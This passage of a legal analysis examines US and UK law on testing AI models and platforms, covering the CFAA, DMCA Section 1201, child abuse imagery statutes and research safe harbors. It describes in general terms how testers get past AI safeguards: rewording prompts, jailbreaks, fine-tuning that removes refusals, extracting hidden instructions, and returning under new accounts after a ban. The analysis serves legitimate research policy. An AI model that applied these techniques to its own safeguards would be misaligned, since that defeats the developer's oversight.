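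OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway after Doximity bought Pathway. In February 2026, Judge Richard Stearns in Massachusetts let the computer fraud claim against Doximity go ahead, along with a contract claim, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reported. The companies settled in October, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026).

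At that early stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, and OpenEvidence had alleged false identities as well as prompts. A login reserved for health professionals is a gate in the *Van Buren* sense, and someone who borrows a doctor's number to get past it resembles a conventional hacker. The case therefore poses little threat to researchers who sign up under their own names for a chatbot that is open to everyone, but it is a warning to anyone who would pose as a doctor to test a medical AI.

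### Is tricking a model hacking?

Legal scholars took up this question before chatbots became popular. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2019), Evtimov and colleagues started from an experiment in which several of them, without breaking into a computer, had altered a stop sign so that the image recognition software used in driverless cars would read it as a speed limit sign. They warned that if the law fit such attacks poorly, it could leave dangerous conduct unpunished, give companies too little reason to secure their models, and discourage research. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* attributed the difficulty to the CFAA's reliance on the concepts of access and damage, since an attacker may not need to break into the system or make any lasting change to it.

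Kumar, Penney and colleagues wrote *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) while *Van Buren* was still before the Supreme Court. They examined the main kinds of attack, including copying a model through its answers, recovering its training data and poisoning that data. Appeals courts disagreed about the CFAA at the time, so the same experiment could be lawful in one part of the country and illegal in another. Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would read the law narrowly, as it did, and argued that a narrow reading would improve the security of AI systems in the long run. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Kumar treat the law on prompt injection as still uncertain after *Van Buren*.

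*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) is more confident that getting around a model's safeguards is not hacking. If a user rewords a request until the model answers it, the article says "it seems a stretch to call that hacking", because the user has not bypassed any code restriction or faked a password. It says the same of someone who fine-tunes a downloadable model to remove its safeguards, since the developer has already handed over the whole model.

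That is the better reading, at least for prompts that produce new text. A safety filter screens requests by their content, not by who sends them, and it doesn't protect stored material that only some customers may access. But the argument is weaker for products in which a separate program blocks forbidden requests before they reach the model. A developer can call that program a technical barrier, and a judge might find the comparison with a lock persuasive. It is also weaker when the tester extracts something that already exists, such as the chatbot's hidden instructions.

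### Four worked cases

Suppose a researcher pays for an ordinary account and sends a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gives advice on self-harm. Under settled law, her motive cannot make her access unauthorised, and she may enter the service with her own login. The developer can still argue that its terms or its filter put parts of the service off limits. Both arguments are weak, but the one about the filter is stronger if she tries to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, because the developer keeps that text from every customer, which makes it more like a file in a folder she has no permission to open. Sending so many prompts that the service slows for others could also lead to a claim of damage. If she runs a downloaded model on her own computer, she accesses no one else's machine, so the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has almost no bearing on the test.

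Suppose a developer closes a researcher's account, and she signs up again with a different email address and payment card to finish her study. Under settled Ninth Circuit law, a company can revoke permission, and a person who knowingly continues after that acts without authorisation. The *Perplexity* decision does not help her, because she is the user.

It is arguable whether closing an account revokes the person's permission. An automatic message that an account "has been deactivated" is weaker evidence of this than a lawyer's letter telling her to stay away. She can also argue that she was allowed in, because the sign-up page was open to everyone and gave her a working login. The developer would answer that she got the login by hiding who she was. If its terms forbid banned users to return, as Anthropic's do, they would help to prove that she knew she lacked permission. The CFAA's separate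 fraud offence is less of a worry, because it exempts cases in which the fraud sought and obtained only the use of a computer, and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. This exemption covers most people who only want to keep prompting.

**Other people's data.** Some prompts make a model reproduce names and telephone numbers from its training data. No court has ruled on whether extracting this information is unauthorised access, but it probably isn't. The information is spread through the model's weights, which process every customer's prompts, so the tester has not entered an area that is closed to her.

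The legal analysis changes if the prompts return another customer's conversations or uploaded files. Deliberately entering someone else's account is a standard example of exceeding authorised access, but it is debatable whether prompting a chatbot counts as entering. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Perplexity* could count against the tester, because if software is only a tool, she is the one who opened the file. She could reply that the developer's own system opened the file and sent it to her. Intent also matters. A tester who comes across a stranger's medical question by accident has not intentionally accessed it, but one who sends another prompt to see more probably has. Stopping at the first sign of sensitive data, as disclosure policies require, therefore also reduces the tester's legal risk.

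**Servers and connected tools.** Many AI products can run code, browse the web or search a company's documents. If a tester uses the model to escape the isolated environment where its code runs and reads files on the developer's servers, the CFAA applies as it would to any other intrusion, even though she typed English instead of code. Deleting or changing those files also counts as damage under the CFAA. If the model is connected to another company's system, the developer's permission does not cover that system.

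The limits of the permitted area are less clear. A customer who is allowed to run code in the environment is presumably also allowed to look around in it, but she may not be told where it ends. If she gives an agent a harmless task and it gets into a closed database on its own, it is hard to say that she accessed the database intentionally. The court in *Perplexity* left open whether its answer would differ for agents with more autonomy, and did not say who would then be responsible.

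### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Justice Department's 2022 policy on the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* is best known for protecting good-faith security research, but other parts of it protect AI testers more. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if computer code or configuration divides the system into areas and the person entered one they had no right to enter under any conditions. They may not base such a charge solely on a breach of the terms of a web service that lets the public register, free or paid, "without human intervention". The policy's examples of conduct not to charge include creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, which is close to what the *Sandvig* researchers wanted to do.

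These rules apply whatever the tester is looking for, so they benefit a researcher who tests a public chatbot for racial bias as much as one who looks for security holes. The narrow definition of security research matters most when the tester has gone beyond valid access. Under the policy, a clause that ends permission automatically on a breach has no effect, but prosecutors will treat access as unauthorised once the owner has expressly revoked it and the person has understood the message. A banned tester has to rely on the research exception, which may cover her if she returned to confirm a flaw that exposes other users' accounts, but not if she returned to finish a study of bias.

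The policy also lists evidence that can prove a defendant knew access was unauthorised, including the presence of technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed. A prosecutor could cite a chatbot's repeated refusals, but these would show at most that the tester knew the developer objected. The prosecutor would still have to identify a closed area that the tester entered.

The Justice Department has not changed its charging policy in response to HackerOne's request for guidance on AI research. In May 2026 its manual still contained the May 2022 version, whose research exception covers only work on security flaws. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing charges, and that section can advise them on how the exception applies to a particular case. It could interpret the exception broadly enough to cover AI safety testing, but a researcher has no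 way to find out beforehand.

The policy also does not stop a developer from suing, as the law firm Jenner & Block pointed out in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* (Mondaq). The department can withdraw the policy at any time. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, so a later administration could in principle charge someone for a test that the current policy protects. A defendant who had relied on the policy would have a strong argument that the charge was unfair.

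### State computer crime laws

The federal policy does not bind state prosecutors, and every state has its own computer crime law. California's law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), matters most because many developers are headquartered there. It makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and take, copy or use data without permission. Companies can also sue under it without proving a $5,000 loss.

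Courts have narrowed the CDAFA in ways that help testers. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a customer who is allowed to take data does not violate the Act by using a method that the terms forbid. That should protect a researcher who automates her prompts. In *Perplexity*, the court rejected Amazon's CDAFA claim for the same reason it rejected the federal claim. But in September 2025, a federal judge in Los Angeles let the website Famous Birthdays proceed with a claim that a competitor had bypassed technical measures to scrape its data (Bloomberg Law, *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit*, 2025). A developer would argue that its safety filter is such a measure.

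Texas law is stricter on testers than the CFAA. It prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without the owner's effective consent, and consent is not effective if the person obtained it by deception or used it "for a purpose other than that for which the consent was given". In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court refused to read a purpose limit into the CFAA, but that decision interprets only the federal statute. Texas also lets the victim of a knowing or intentional violation sue. SpaceXSI, whose terms send disputes to Texas courts, could argue that it consented to ordinary use but not to adversarial tests.

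## Can a test break copyright law or laws on illegal content?

A tester who is allowed to use a computer can still break the law by bypassing a digital lock on its software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans this separately from copyright infringement. In 2024, the US Copyright Office concluded that the usual AI testing methods, including jailbreak prompts, probably fall outside Section 1201. Testers run a far greater risk if they make a model produce sexual images of children, because creating such an image can be a crime even with the developer's consent.

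### What Section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical lock that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so the section covers software as well as films and music. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) defines the key terms. To circumvent a lock is to decrypt or unscramble the work, or to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the lock, without the copyright owner's authority. A lock effectively controls access if, in its normal operation, a user has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. DVD encryption and passwords both fit this definition.

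Because the definition depends on the copyright owner's authority, a developer can permit tests that get past the locks on its own software but not the locks on another company's software, even if both are part of the same product.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue and, without proving a loss, claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every prompt as a separate act, a bias study with 1,000 prompts could cost the researcher $200,000 to $2.5 million. Circumvention is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. A professor who publishes a paper has little to fear from the criminal provision, but a prosecutor could argue that a freelancer who looks for flaws to collect rewards is seeking financial gain.

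Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into Section 1201, including one for encryption research, and created a procedure for temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt a class of works on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that petitioners must show that the ban is hampering lawful uses of those works, or probably will within the next three years. The Librarian can exempt the act of circumvention but not the supply of tools for it, which Section 1201 bans separately, so a researcher who is allowed to bypass an access control may still be barred from sharing the program that does it.

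The cryptographer Matthew Green and others challenged the whole ban under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected the challenge in August 2024, so they still had to rely on the exemptions.

### The request for an AI exemption

In the 2023–24 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for people who get past access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no legal wording, filed no opening evidence and did not speak at the hearing, so others made most of the case. They included HackerOne, the company OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research. All of them wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs as well as bias. The Council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover AI systems that do not generate content.

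Their main argument was that the existing exemption for good-faith security research protected people who broke a digital lock to find a security hole, but might not protect people who did so to find racial discrimination. HackerOne gave the example of AI that worsens discrimination in housing and lending. The Council argued that the research was fair use because it copied little or none of the developer's code and did not compete with the product.

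A group of academics joined in the reply round. Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who had both worked on the 2024 safe harbor proposal, represented the group at a later meeting. The academics described how researchers get around refusals and suspensions, and warned that the threat of DMCA liability worsened the fear of losing an account. They replaced the word "alignment" in the Council's draft with "trustworthiness", which they considered a broader and more common term. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that in August 2024 both groups still wanted an exemption "not limited to security or safety".

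The opponents were an app industry association, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of entertainment companies and trade groups. The licensing bodies feared that the exemption would apply to any player or television with built-in AI. The entertainment coalition complained that nobody had identified the digital locks researchers needed to break. Its lawyer, Steven Englund, said at the April 2024 hearing that if fear of breaching a service's terms was stopping projects, the Copyright Office could do nothing about it.

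The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024, and Senator Mark Warner wrote in May. Both stressed the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, agreed, but the statute required her to decide whether Section 1201 was preventing that research, and the letters could not provide evidence that it was.

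### Is a safety filter a lock?

The Register limited her analysis to AI systems that companies run on their own servers, because the supporters had given no example of a problem with other systems. She then examined the barriers that researchers said they had to get past.

| Barrier | How testers get past it | The Register's view |
|---|---|---|
| Login or account ban | Opening a new account or borrowing a colleague's | A login is a lock, but entering valid credentials does not circumvent it |
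| Rate limit | Adding delays automatically, or switching internet addresses | Probably not a lock, and adding delays is closer to compliance |
| Input or output filter | Rewording the request | Not a lock on the evidence presented |
| Refusal training | Jailbreak prompts or fine-tuning | Not a lock on the evidence presented |

The Register's finding on accounts follows most federal trial courts, which have held that using a working password without permission does not circumvent the login. Breaking the login system itself would be different. A researcher who signs up again after a ban is therefore fairly safe under Section 1201, although the same conduct may be unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Register added that she was not approving of such conduct.

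A rate limit restricts how quickly a customer can send prompts. The customer only has to wait, not supply anything, to gain access, and OpenAI's documentation shows customers how to write code that adds the delays. The evidence on switching addresses was limited. The Register relied partly on a 2016 decision in which a judge refused to treat blocking certain internet providers as an access control, because people could reach the same website through other providers.

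The Register reasoned that a user does not need a key to get past filters and refusal training, because an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts will produce an answer. The system also handles a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt. The technique she considered closest to conventional circumvention was adding a string of apparently random characters that makes the model comply, but she doubted that even this disables anything. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but studies had found that this also happens by accident when a customer trains the model on harmless data, so refusal training is unlikely to count as an effective lock.

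A developer could answer with *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which binds federal trial courts in California. Blizzard's online game *World of Warcraft* used a program called Warden to scan players' computers for cheating software and shut out anyone who had it. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden controlled access to the game world, and that a company selling software designed to evade it had violated Section 1201. The court did not require a link to copyright infringement. A filter that checks every prompt before it reaches the model resembles Warden in some ways. But the filter refuses a request without shutting the customer out of the service, and a successful jailbreak usually leads the model to write new text rather than giving access to an existing copyrighted work, as evading Warden did.

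The comparison is stronger when a tester extracts something that already exists, such as the chatbot's hidden instructions. The Register has to consult NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. NTIA (2024) agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits but not about hidden instructions. It argued that a prompt circumvents a technical lock when it makes a model reveal instructions the model was trained to keep secret.

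The Register's reading fits the statute better. A locked work is one that a user can reach by doing something the owner has authorised, such as entering a password, but a developer that hides its instructions normally gives customers no authorised way to see them. If such a prompt circumvents a lock, as NTIA's reading implies, a developer could also claim that a researcher who publishes the prompt has published a circumvention tool, and no temporary exemption can cover tools.

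### Why the Register refused

The Register recommended against the exemption because it would not have solved the problem. Developers could suspend accounts, restrict use, change a model during a study or withhold information about it, whether or not Section 1201 applied. In her view, the harm came from the platforms' control of access and their terms of service, and she had no power over either. She countered the exemption's supporters by citing a warning in the safe harbor proposal by Longpre and colleagues that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

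The supporters' evidence was also weak. They cited *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks. Its researchers had cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot by the Chinese company Baidu, because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. But the researchers did not say that Section 1201 had deterred them, and they had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reported trouble. The artist Reid Southen finished his project on Midjourney by opening two more accounts after his first bans. The Register found no project that anyone had dropped because of Section 1201.

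NTIA accepted the academics' more general statements about a chilling effect. It also pointed out that a researcher may risk a breach of contract but not the heavier penalties of Section 1201. That is a fair point, and people rarely publish that they abandoned a project. But the supporters could have submitted detailed statements from researchers about work they had given up, with names withheld if necessary.

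Another flaw in the proposed wording was that it would have protected only people who used a device they had lawfully acquired or who had permission from the computer's owner or operator. A researcher who tests a company's chatbot against its wishes meets neither condition, and one who has the company's permission has little need for an exemption. NTIA suggested dropping the requirement. The Register replied that she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption for unauthorised work on other people's servers, partly because high-volume testing uses computing power that the company pays for.

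She also worried that an exemption could harm researchers by implying that jailbreaking without one is illegal. The Librarian adopted her recommendation in an October 2024 final rule, available on GovInfo.

Some supporters welcomed the reasons for the refusal, including HackerOne in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The latter lists jailbreak prompts and new accounts among the techniques that do not by themselves violate Section 1201. A defendant can use the refusal to show a judge that the government's copyright experts doubt that such techniques break the law. But the Register repeatedly limited her conclusions to the evidence before her, and courts do not have to follow them. A developer's promise not to sue under Section 1201 would give researchers more certainty about that developer's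 claims.

She thought that the research, if it copied anything protected at all, would be fair use of the developer's software. Her finding doesn't settle whether a researcher may publish a photograph, song lyric or news article that the model reproduced from its training data. Publishing a small example to show that the model memorised it has a good claim to be fair use, because the example is evidence for a finding about the model. The claim is weaker for publishing a dataset of thousands of complete articles. The owner of a registered work can ask for up to $30,000 in damages without proving a loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

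### What the security research exemption may still cover

The existing exemption for good-faith security research remains in force. It allows people to circumvent locks on computer programs, but only for work on security flaws and vulnerabilities. Its definition of good-faith security research is much the same as the one in the Justice Department's later charging policy. The researcher must also lawfully own the device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. The exemption gives no protection under other laws, such as the CFAA.

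For AI, the exemption is most useful when the model runs on something the researcher owns. Suppose a company sells a home robot and encrypts the software that controls it. If a researcher buys the robot and decrypts the software to find out whether a stranger could take control of it, her work fits the exemption well. If she does the same to test whether the robot responds less reliably to people with a foreign accent, she has to argue that the bias is a vulnerability.

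NTIA asked the Register to interpret the exemption so that some biased or infringing outputs would count as security flaws. She declined because nobody had formally asked to expand the exemption and the evidence might not have justified it. She also expected the conditions on ownership and permission to exclude most of the supporters' work anyway. She did not rule out that a harmful output can be a security flaw, so a researcher could still argue this in court, particularly if the output endangers the device's users.

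A better petition might come from a researcher who owns a phone or robot and has had to drop a bias study because the model on it is encrypted. That researcher would have the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024. Decrypting the model would also come much closer to the statute's definition of circumvention than rewording a prompt does. Whether copyright protects a model's weights is still unsettled, but it usually protects the software around them.

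### The current round

The Copyright Office opened the next round in June 2026 and accepted petitions until 24 August. Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, computer scientists who helped win the security research exemption in 2015, asked for its renewal. In their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), they reported that one of them had continued to face threats of legal action over research on voting systems, and that software companies had threatened journalists who reported on security research. These threats support the need for the exemption, although none of them involved AI.

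On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review after opponents submitted new evidence. The security research exemption is therefore on course to continue from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office grouped the contested renewal and the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' evidence, 22 February 2027 for opponents' evidence and 22 March 2027 for replies.

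It is less clear whether AI testing is one of the ten classes. An investor newsletter, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), names six of them, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of these is about AI research, but the other four are not named. Gayed quotes the notice's passage on AI, which confirms that academics may break locks to compile training data under the existing exemptions for text and data mining. That helps people who build models for research, but it does not cover getting past a chatbot's safeguards. If AI testing is not among the remaining classes, supporters will have to wait for the following round, whose exemptions would not start until October 2030.

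The medical device dispute shows how much the quality of evidence matters. The manufacturers' trade association submitted sworn declarations from executives about how companies license their repair software, and the Office found that the new evidence might cast doubt on the earlier record.

### Tests whose output is a crime

The Hacking Policy Council said the security exemption might not protect some research, such as manipulating a model into producing synthetic child abuse material. No exemption from Section 1201 could make that lawful.

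A developer's permission matters under the CFAA because the offence is using a computer without permission. The laws on child sexual abuse imagery protect children and the public, so the developer's consent is not a defence. Even if the developer waives its terms, promises not to sue and invites the test in writing, the state can still prosecute the tester. The developer may also have to report the tester, because US law requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to inform the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

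US federal law treats a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a real picture of a child engaged in sexual conduct. It also covers images created or altered to show an identifiable child in such conduct. If the image shows no identifiable child, a defendant can escape conviction under this law by proving that nobody used a real child to produce it. It is uncertain how this defence applies to images from a model that learned from photographs of real children.

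Prosecutors can also use Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which bans obscene images of child sexual abuse, including drawings, even if the child never existed. Producing, distributing or receiving one carries a sentence of at least five years. Courts decide whether an image is obscene partly by asking whether the work has serious scientific value. That question concerns the work rather than the tester's motive for making it, so the purpose of her study may not protect her.

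The Constitution provides some protection for keeping obscene material at home. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on it to dismiss a possession charge against Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors accused of making abuse images with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The government appealed. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead, so even if the ruling stands, it does not help a tester who has to produce an image to learn whether a model can.

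The federal statutes contain no general exception for research. A person charged with possession has a defence if she had fewer than three images and, without showing them to anyone else, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This protects a tester who gets such an image by accident while testing for something else, but it doesn't help someone measuring how often a model produces them, since that requires many attempts. The defence also does not apply to a charge of production.

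Researchers in the United States therefore have to look for indirect evidence. If the developer cooperates, they can test, with image generation switched off, whether its filter blocks a dangerous request. They can also examine training data without looking at the pictures. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, by comparing digital fingerprints of its images with those of known abuse material. The study identified more than 1,000 matches, which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped to confirm. These methods reduce the legal risk, but they can't show how the finished model behaves when someone tries hard to misuse it.

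### The UK's authorised testers

In England and Wales it is an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child or a "pseudo-photograph", an image that looks like a photograph. The maximum sentence is ten years. People who only possess such images have a defence if they prove a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a university lecturer said the pictures were for research. The High Court accepted that genuine research could be a legitimate reason but told courts to treat such claims with scepticism. The defence does not cover making an image, which includes generating one.

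In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate organisations as authorised testers. These could include AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. Testers could check whether a model's safeguards prevent it from producing child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who have not consented. The government planned to bring in experts on AI and child safety to help design the conditions for testing, including how to keep the material from leaking and how to look after the people who have to view it.

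Even if Parliament approved the amendment, no one could begin testing until ministers had designated the tester and set the conditions. A doctoral student would probably have to work through a designated organisation. The proposal also let developers refuse testing, though the children's charity NSPCC argued that it should be compulsory for developers. A tester in London who sends prompts to servers in the United States could not use a UK designation as a defence in an American court.

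Even so, the UK model can offer protection that a developer's safe harbor cannot, because the permission comes from the state. The state also decides who may test before testing starts. Canada leaves that decision to the courts, which can acquit a person who had a legitimate purpose related to science if the activity posed no undue risk of harm to children. Anyone can raise this defence, but a researcher learns whether it applies only after being charged. For material this harmful, advance authorisation is better, both for the researcher and for keeping the images under control.

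### Other restricted content

For most other dangerous outputs, the law depends more on the tester's intent or what the tester does with them. In the United States, distributing instructions for making a bomb is a federal crime if the person intends someone to use them for a violent crime, or knows that the recipient plans to. A tester who gets such instructions from a chatbot and reports them privately to the developer has neither that intent nor that knowledge. UK law is stricter. Merely possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence there, although since 2019 the statute has expressly recognised academic research as a reasonable excuse.

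The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. The Act does not cover private tests, and it exempts good-faith disclosure for a legitimate scientific purpose. A researcher can usually avoid the problem by using pictures of adults who have agreed to take part. Extracted personal data is harder to avoid, since the people concerned do not know about the test. In the European Union, a researcher who stores names and telephone numbers extracted from a model needs a legal basis under data protection law, and the developer cannot waive those people's rights.

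## What protection was proposed for research on social media, and what happened to it?

The United States has no general safe harbor for independent research on how social media platforms work and what effects they have. The leading proposal is a draft bill that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in January 2022 in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*. It would protect researchers and journalists who collect data from social media in ways that the platforms' terms forbid. Senators have put versions of it into several bills, but Congress has passed none of them. The social network X has sued two nonprofits over critical reports. One got the case dismissed within eight months, though X has appealed. The other was still fighting its case in 2026, after spending millions of dollars.

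### Why researchers collect their own data

Social media companies give outsiders some data, but the Institute lists many faults in it. Researchers at New York University found that Facebook's public library of political ads left out tens of thousands of them. The version that researchers could search automatically also didn't show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Social Science One, a partnership through which Facebook shared data with selected academics, took almost two years to release its first data, and Facebook later admitted that the data contained major errors. *Seeing the Digital Sphere* (Bode and Chapman, 2025) points out that Meta, Reddit and X have all removed data tools that were once widely available.

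Researchers therefore gather their own evidence, mostly in three ways. They scrape, using a program to copy public posts from the site. They also ask users to donate data. The news organisation The Markup, for example, paid Facebook users to install a browser that recorded what Facebook showed them, and found that the company was still recommending political groups after it had promised to stop. Researchers also create research accounts, as the project TheirTube did when it used six accounts to imitate YouTube users with different political views.

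Facebook's terms prohibited automated data collection without permission and any account that did not belong to a real person using their everyday name. They also prohibited helping others do these things, and were written to bind even people who had left Facebook.

### Facebook's refusal and the Ad Observer dispute

Journalists at the website Gizmodo built a tool for studying how Facebook chose the people it recommended as friends. They found that Facebook had recommended sex workers to their own clients, even though the workers had carefully kept their two identities separate. The tool kept the data on each user's computer unless the user chose to share it. Facebook wrote to Gizmodo claiming that the tool broke its terms.

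In August 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add an exception to its terms allowing scraping and research accounts for work that served the public interest and protected users' privacy. Facebook acknowledged that its terms sometimes impeded important research. It considered the request for several months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

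Facebook had reason to worry because newspapers had reported earlier that year that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had collected data on tens of millions of its users through a personality quiz and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. While it is running, a scholar's scraper can look much like a data broker's. The Institute replies that the law already makes such distinctions. US health privacy law, for instance, lets researchers use medical records, in some circumstances without the patients' consent. But a review board normally has to approve such use beforehand, and the Institute did not want anyone to approve platform research beforehand, which weakens the comparison.

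The dispute that made the issue famous began two years later, in the autumn of 2020, when Facebook demanded that Laura Edelson, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and Damon McCoy, a professor there, stop running a browser extension called Ad Observer. Volunteers who installed it sent the researchers the ads they saw on Facebook, with limited information about why Facebook had shown them those ads. Facebook cited its ban on automated collection. The researchers refused to stop, and in August 2021 Facebook suspended their accounts, which also cut off their access to its ad library interface and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts.

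Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Facebook also cited its duties under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days later the FTC's acting head of consumer protection, Samuel Levine, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

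The Knight Institute represents Edelson and McCoy, so it is not a neutral source, but the letter and the suspensions are public. Facebook never sued the two researchers, because it could disrupt their work without going to court. A law that only blocked lawsuits would not have restored their accounts.

### What the draft bill would protect

The Institute's draft would bar civil claims and criminal charges against a person for collecting certain information from a platform for a research or newsgathering project, if the project met a list of conditions. Suppose a researcher wants to know which dieting videos a platform recommends to teenagers. She opens 20 accounts that give the user's age as 14 and uses a script to record what appears. The platform's terms forbid both the false ages and the script.

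The draft bill requires the FTC to write rules on which methods qualify, which must include automated collection, donated data and research accounts. Researchers may use an account only for the project, must close it when they no longer need it, and must take reasonable measures to avoid misleading the platform's users. Accounts that only watch videos easily meet the last condition, but an account that befriends real teenagers might not.

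The information must also be of a kind the bill covers, namely public posts, ads and what the platform tells users about how advertisers targeted them. A post can be public even if people must log in to see it, so the recommended videos would normally count. The FTC could add other kinds of information if collecting them would not unduly burden users' privacy. It would also have to decide hard cases, such as whether posts are public in a group of 50,000 people that admits anyone who asks. The Institute left such questions to the agency because platforms differ and keep changing.

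The project must aim to inform the general public about matters of public concern, and the researcher may not use the data for anything else. If she later sells it to an advertising company, she loses her protection, even if she began in good faith. She also may not provide the data to a government entity. This restriction keeps the safe harbor from being used for state surveillance, but read literally, it would also stop her from giving her recordings to a child safety regulator. She could still publish her findings for the regulator to read.

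To protect privacy, the researcher would have to guard the data against theft and accidental disclosure. She could not publish anything that would readily identify a user without that user's consent, unless the user was a public official or public figure. The FTC would set the details. Platforms with more than 100 million monthly users would have to report to the FTC each year on whether the rules on privacy and research accounts were protecting their users.

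Finally, the project must not "materially burden" the technical operation of the platform. Twenty accounts watching videos would not do that, but a program that tried to copy the whole site might.

The draft protects only the collection of information. A platform could still sue a researcher for defamation if her report accused it of pushing anorexia videos at children. The clause would bar any civil claim over the collection itself, including one by a user whose public posts she had copied, although the Institute's explanation describes only a defence against platforms.

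### Projects instead of credentials

Anyone could use the safe harbor, with or without a university post or press card. The Institute gives several reasons for protecting projects instead of listing who qualifies. Much useful work comes from people without formal credentials. The term "journalist" is hard to define, and a law that defined it narrowly might violate the First Amendment. If platforms or the government could decide who counts as a researcher, they could exclude their critics.

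These are good reasons, but opening the safe harbor to anyone who meets its conditions leaves researchers uncertain whether they are protected. Each researcher would have to judge for herself whether her project qualified and, if the platform sued, prove it in court. Her purpose and the adequacy of her privacy measures are questions of fact, which a judge often can't settle early in a lawsuit, so a platform with a weak case could still make her pay for months of litigation. Detailed FTC rules would reduce this problem. Advance approval would remove most of it, but would give the approving body a veto over research.

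Platforms could keep their technical barriers and add new ones, because these also stop commercial data brokers and spies. The Institute expected many researchers to get past them anyway, since their projects are much smaller. The draft would protect researchers who did so if they met its other conditions, apparently even if they opened a research account after a ban. That would be a real change, because returning after a ban creates most of the risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), even after *Van Buren*. But a platform could close the new account too, and the draft gives the researcher no right to have it restored.

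### The proposal in Congress

Before the Institute published its paper, Senators Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Rob Portman had copied the Institute's text almost word for word into their draft Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The draft came out in 2021, and the sponsors formally introduced the bill in 2022 and again in June 2023 (Perrino, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, 2023). Coons and the Republican Bill Cassidy introduced the current version on 1 December 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025).

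The safe harbor is a small part of the Act. Under its main programme, researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. If it approved a proposal, the companies would have to make the research possible, subject to strict privacy protections. They would also have to publish a library of ads, statistics about content moderation, real-time data about viral posts and descriptions of their ranking algorithms, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). The safe harbor and the disclosure requirements complement each other because researchers can't see most internal data without a company's help, but they need to collect some data independently to check whether the company has handed over everything.

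In 2025 Coons also tried to pass the safe harbor by itself, drafting a U.S. Senate amendment that would have attached it to a bill against the sexual exploitation of children. The amendment's wording differs from the Institute's in several ways that matter to researchers.

| | Knight Institute draft (2022) | Coons amendment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
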